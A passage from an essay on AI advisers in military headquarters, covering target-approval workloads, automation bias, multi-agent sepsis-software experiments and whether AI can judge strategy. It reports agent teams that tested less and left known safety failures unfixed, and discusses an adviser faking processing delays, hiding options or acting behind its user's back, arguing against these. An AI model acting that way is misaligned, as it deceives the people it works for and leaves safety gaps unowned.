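However, neither group differed clearly from people who answered no questions. After Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, examining assumptions was associated with less accurate feedback than answering no questions. So it is unclear which questions an adviser should ask, but users' ratings seem a poor way to choose them.

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, advise planners to think about a problem before consulting AI. In a war game at the US Army War College in July 2025, a team took its first plan from GPT-4o and needed thirty minutes to notice that it lacked the resources to carry the plan out. Even then, one member defended the plan by saying, "The machine said it was okay." This was a single game with an old model and no comparison team.

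### Responsibility in teams of AI agents

Some of the staff who review proposals may soon be AI agents, and dividing work among agents creates its own problem. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had agents write software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

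No program could meet both. Of 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 per patient on average, and the $1,000 limit would pay for treating only 14. Someone had to decide how many deaths to risk to save money, which is a higher-level judgement.

Single agents mostly gave more weight to catching cases than teams of nine agents, made up of a manager and the eight coders it divided the programming among. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and about five or less for the remaining two. But Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. It is therefore hard to predict how a team of agents will behave from how the same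 model behaves alone or in a team on a different task.

Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, and when they noticed that it missed sick patients, they were less likely to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but the link was much weaker on the news task. Neither reviewing one another's work nor using a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and able to change any part of it.

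Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models and did not vary speed. But a headquarters that divides its approvals among more people or agents to go faster also divides responsibility, and may lose the one person who would have asked whether the whole plan made sense.

### Advising a headquarters on 120 proposals

Suppose a headquarters asks an AI adviser to help it approve 120 proposals a day instead of 40. Its chief, like the one in the earlier example, already spends four hours a day on reviews. The adviser could begin by asking which decisions the headquarters could reverse. Perhaps 80 of the proposals are to move fuel or redirect drones, which an officer can cancel by telephone, and the other 40 are for strikes, which cannot be undone.

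| Proposals | Number | Who decides | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving fuel and redirecting drones | 80 | A written rule, with a deputy checking eight at random | 48 minutes |
| Strikes on vehicles near the front | 28 | Deputies, at six minutes each | 2 hours 48 minutes |
| Strikes on buildings | 12 | The chief, at 12 minutes each | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The chief now spends less total time on reviews but twice as long on each building. The adviser should still check the combined effect of the reversible decisions, because together they may be irreversible. The army can recall any one fuel delivery, but eighty deliveries to the north may commit it to an attack there that nobody has approved.

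The age of the data matters most for the buildings. At Minab, the false label had been in the database for about ten years. If nobody has checked the entries for three of the 12 buildings in six years, the adviser can compare those entries with recent images and public maps within minutes and send any mismatch to a person. If it cannot tell what a building is, it should say so plainly, because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* suggests that the staff may not say so themselves.

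The adviser should also ask who set the deadline and what will happen if it passes. A missile launcher may drive away within the hour, but a warehouse will still be there tomorrow. If the goal of 120 a day comes only from what the software can produce, the adviser should tell the chief that there is no military reason for it. The adviser should also check whether its recommendations change when the deadline is removed, since GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive in Payne's wargame when it faced a deadline.

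If the software considered 600 possible actions and dropped 480 of them, the adviser should find out why. A rule excluding anything that takes more than two days to show results, for example, might have removed an offer of surrender terms to a surrounded garrison. The adviser could show the chief ten randomly chosen discarded options a day. If one in ten discarded options deserved a second look, a day's sample would include at least one of them about 65% of the time, and three days' samples would do so about 96% of the time.

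When the adviser asks who can object, the answer should be a named officer who sees the evidence before the weapon is released and can stop a strike as easily as others can approve it. Replying that everyone is responsible is not enough. Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system, and this did not close the gap on the sepsis task.

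Last, the adviser should ask what senior staff will stop doing. If the chief's calendar shows that target approvals have replaced a Thursday meeting about whether the campaign is working, the adviser should point this out and suggest restoring the meeting. Senior staff may also stop practising their own judgement. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop intuition through practice and that relying on AI erodes it. They base this more on the ideas of the Prussian war theorist Clausewitz than on measurements, but it is a good reason for the chief to work through a few proposals each week without AI.

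A dated record of who recommended what would help the staff learn from failures. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a naval force in a game. They had one AI adviser for attack, another for defence, and 30 seconds for each decision. After a bad result, players often blamed the wrong adviser and changed decisions that had little to do with the failure.

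The adviser can reply to the chief briefly. It could say that 120 a day is workable if deputies take the vehicles and a rule covers the fuel and drones, that three buildings need newer images, and that the software has discarded every slow option. It could add that the Thursday meeting should stay. Then it should help with the approvals.

### When to help without asking

Many requests don't require these questions. If an officer wants 80 fuel orders in the right format, the adviser should format them. It should also go as fast as it can when a crew has seconds to stop a missile and people have set the limits in advance, as White recommends for "predict-act" systems. Getting information to people sooner, as stroke alerts do for specialists, usually leaves them more time for judgement.

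Once the chief has heard a concern and made a decision, the adviser should help carry it out without raising the same concern at every approval. It should speak up again if it learns something new, for example that a recent image shows a playground beside one of the buildings.

### Delay, rivals and noise

The most serious objection to this advice is that delay can kill people. Suppose a missile launcher has a 1% chance of leaving in any given minute, and would go on to kill five people if it escaped. Each minute of waiting then loses 0.05 lives on average. If a check reduces the chance of hitting the wrong target from 10% to 4%, and such a mistake would kill ten people, the check saves 0.6 lives on average. It is worth making if it takes less than 12 minutes. For a warehouse, which cannot move, the same check may be worth making even if it takes a day. Officers will not know these numbers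 exactly, but rough guesses are enough to distinguish the two cases.

Advice can also make people think without delaying them. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants made decisions about medical emergencies against a countdown clock. The AI's recommendation was wrong in about 70 of them. Participants only twice switched to a wrong answer after seeing it, though six others made their first choice after seeing it and got it wrong. One emergency doctor found even wrong advice useful because "it forces me to stop and think".

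The adviser can answer most of its own questions quickly, and only 12 of the 120 proposals get slower treatment. This limits the risk that rivals will act while a headquarters deliberates. Competition between the companies that sell advisers may be a harder problem. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found no evidence that chatbot users valued answers more for taking longer, and found that long waits made them less likely to keep asking questions. A company whose adviser raises awkward questions could lose customers to one whose adviser does not. Armed forces may therefore have to require that the systems they buy raise such questions, just as Talbert proposes requiring his own safeguards.

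Too many warnings make the important ones easy to miss, as doctors have found with drug alerts. Suppose six of the 120 proposals are seriously flawed, and the staff have an hour to investigate warnings at five minutes each. If the adviser flags 60 proposals, including all six flawed ones, the staff can investigate only 12 and will find 1.2 of the flawed ones on average. If it flags only 12, including five flawed ones, the staff can investigate them all and will find about four times as many, even though the adviser missed one.

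### Whether the adviser may slow its user

An adviser that slows its user down may be overstepping. In the waiting version of *To Trust or to Think*, people saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, when the researchers had simply added a delay. Such tricks are common in experiments, but an adviser that did this to a chief would be deceiving the person it works for. An adviser that left out an option it considered rash would also be deceiving the chief, and would put the chief back in the triage trap. It should state its concern openly and leave the decision to whoever has the authority to make it. If an organisation wants compulsory delays, its leaders should impose them and tell the staff.

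The adviser also has to consider who is asking. A junior officer who wants help with 120 approvals cannot change the daily target or save the Thursday meeting. The adviser could offer to draft a note to the chief, but it should not send one without the officer's knowledge. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that agents that act beyond their assigned work can themselves cause harm. Their safety lead could change other agents' work because the manager had openly assigned it that job.

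### Can AI supply the higher-level judgement itself?

So far the adviser has protected people's time for higher-level judgement, but AI may be able to do some of that work itself. A headquarters could then speed up its approvals and have an AI reconsider the campaign's aims every hour.

In *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?*, Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) gave four AI models the oral examination that the college's senior officers take after their core courses. Examiners asked each model prepared questions about strategy and then any follow-up questions they liked. All four models passed. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged an A and the others a B+, and six of the eight examiners rated the AI's overall performance as average or better compared with graduating officers. The examiners knew they were questioning AI, which may have affected the grades they gave.

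Boyce and colleagues conclude that the models showed strategic knowledge but that the examination does not replicate the judgement and reasoning that officers need. Examiners chose the questions, so a model could do well even if it could not detect that a question was the wrong one. ChatGPT kept returning to deterrence theory, and faculty found it hard to steer towards anything else, even with prompting.

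*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether AI can judge which experiment to run next in AI research. The model under test designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best human attempt on each task (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37) and cost about a thirtieth as much. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

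This is better evidence of judgement than an examination, because the models had to make choices before anyone knew the results. But Jaffe and Sherburn gave the models the problem, even though they regard choosing a worthwhile problem as part of good research judgement. They also designed the tasks to give quick feedback. A government choosing the aim of a war has to pick its own problem and may wait years to find out whether it chose well.

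Wilcox and Metcalf doubt that AI can recognise what a problem leaves out. In an exercise in July 2025, army strategists discussed how the United States should respond to a Chinese cyber-attack, and GPT-4o never suggested considering Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot reason about situations without precedent. That conclusion is too strong, because the strategists also overlooked Taiwan, and AI has improved a great deal since GPT-4o.

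The strategist M.L.R. Smith is more open to the possibility. In Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026), he defines strategy as working out how to achieve political ends with the available means when others respond and the outcome is uncertain, and he does not assume that only people can do this. He defines intelligence as the ability to gather, organise and reason from information. He distinguishes it from judgement, which he expects to matter more as machine intelligence becomes abundant. But he leaves open whether AI might eventually exercise judgement too.

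AI can probably do much of this work already, such as listing a plan's assumptions, proposing rival aims and detecting when strikes have stopped producing results. The chief's adviser should offer to do all of these. But someone still has to consider its proposals, and a chief who receives ten good reasons a day to change course but has no time to read them is no better off than before. If every headquarters uses the same model, they may all share its blind spots, which is one of Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's concerns.

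The aims of a war depend partly on what citizens are willing to risk, and citizens can hold a government to account at an election more easily than they can a model. That is a reason not to let AI set the aims as well, even if doing so would avoid the shortage of time. An AI that doesn't set the aims might still notice a bad one without being asked. To find out how often this happens, researchers could give AI models and experienced staff officers a campaign whose purpose no longer makes sense, ask them only for the next day's targets, and record who raises the problem.
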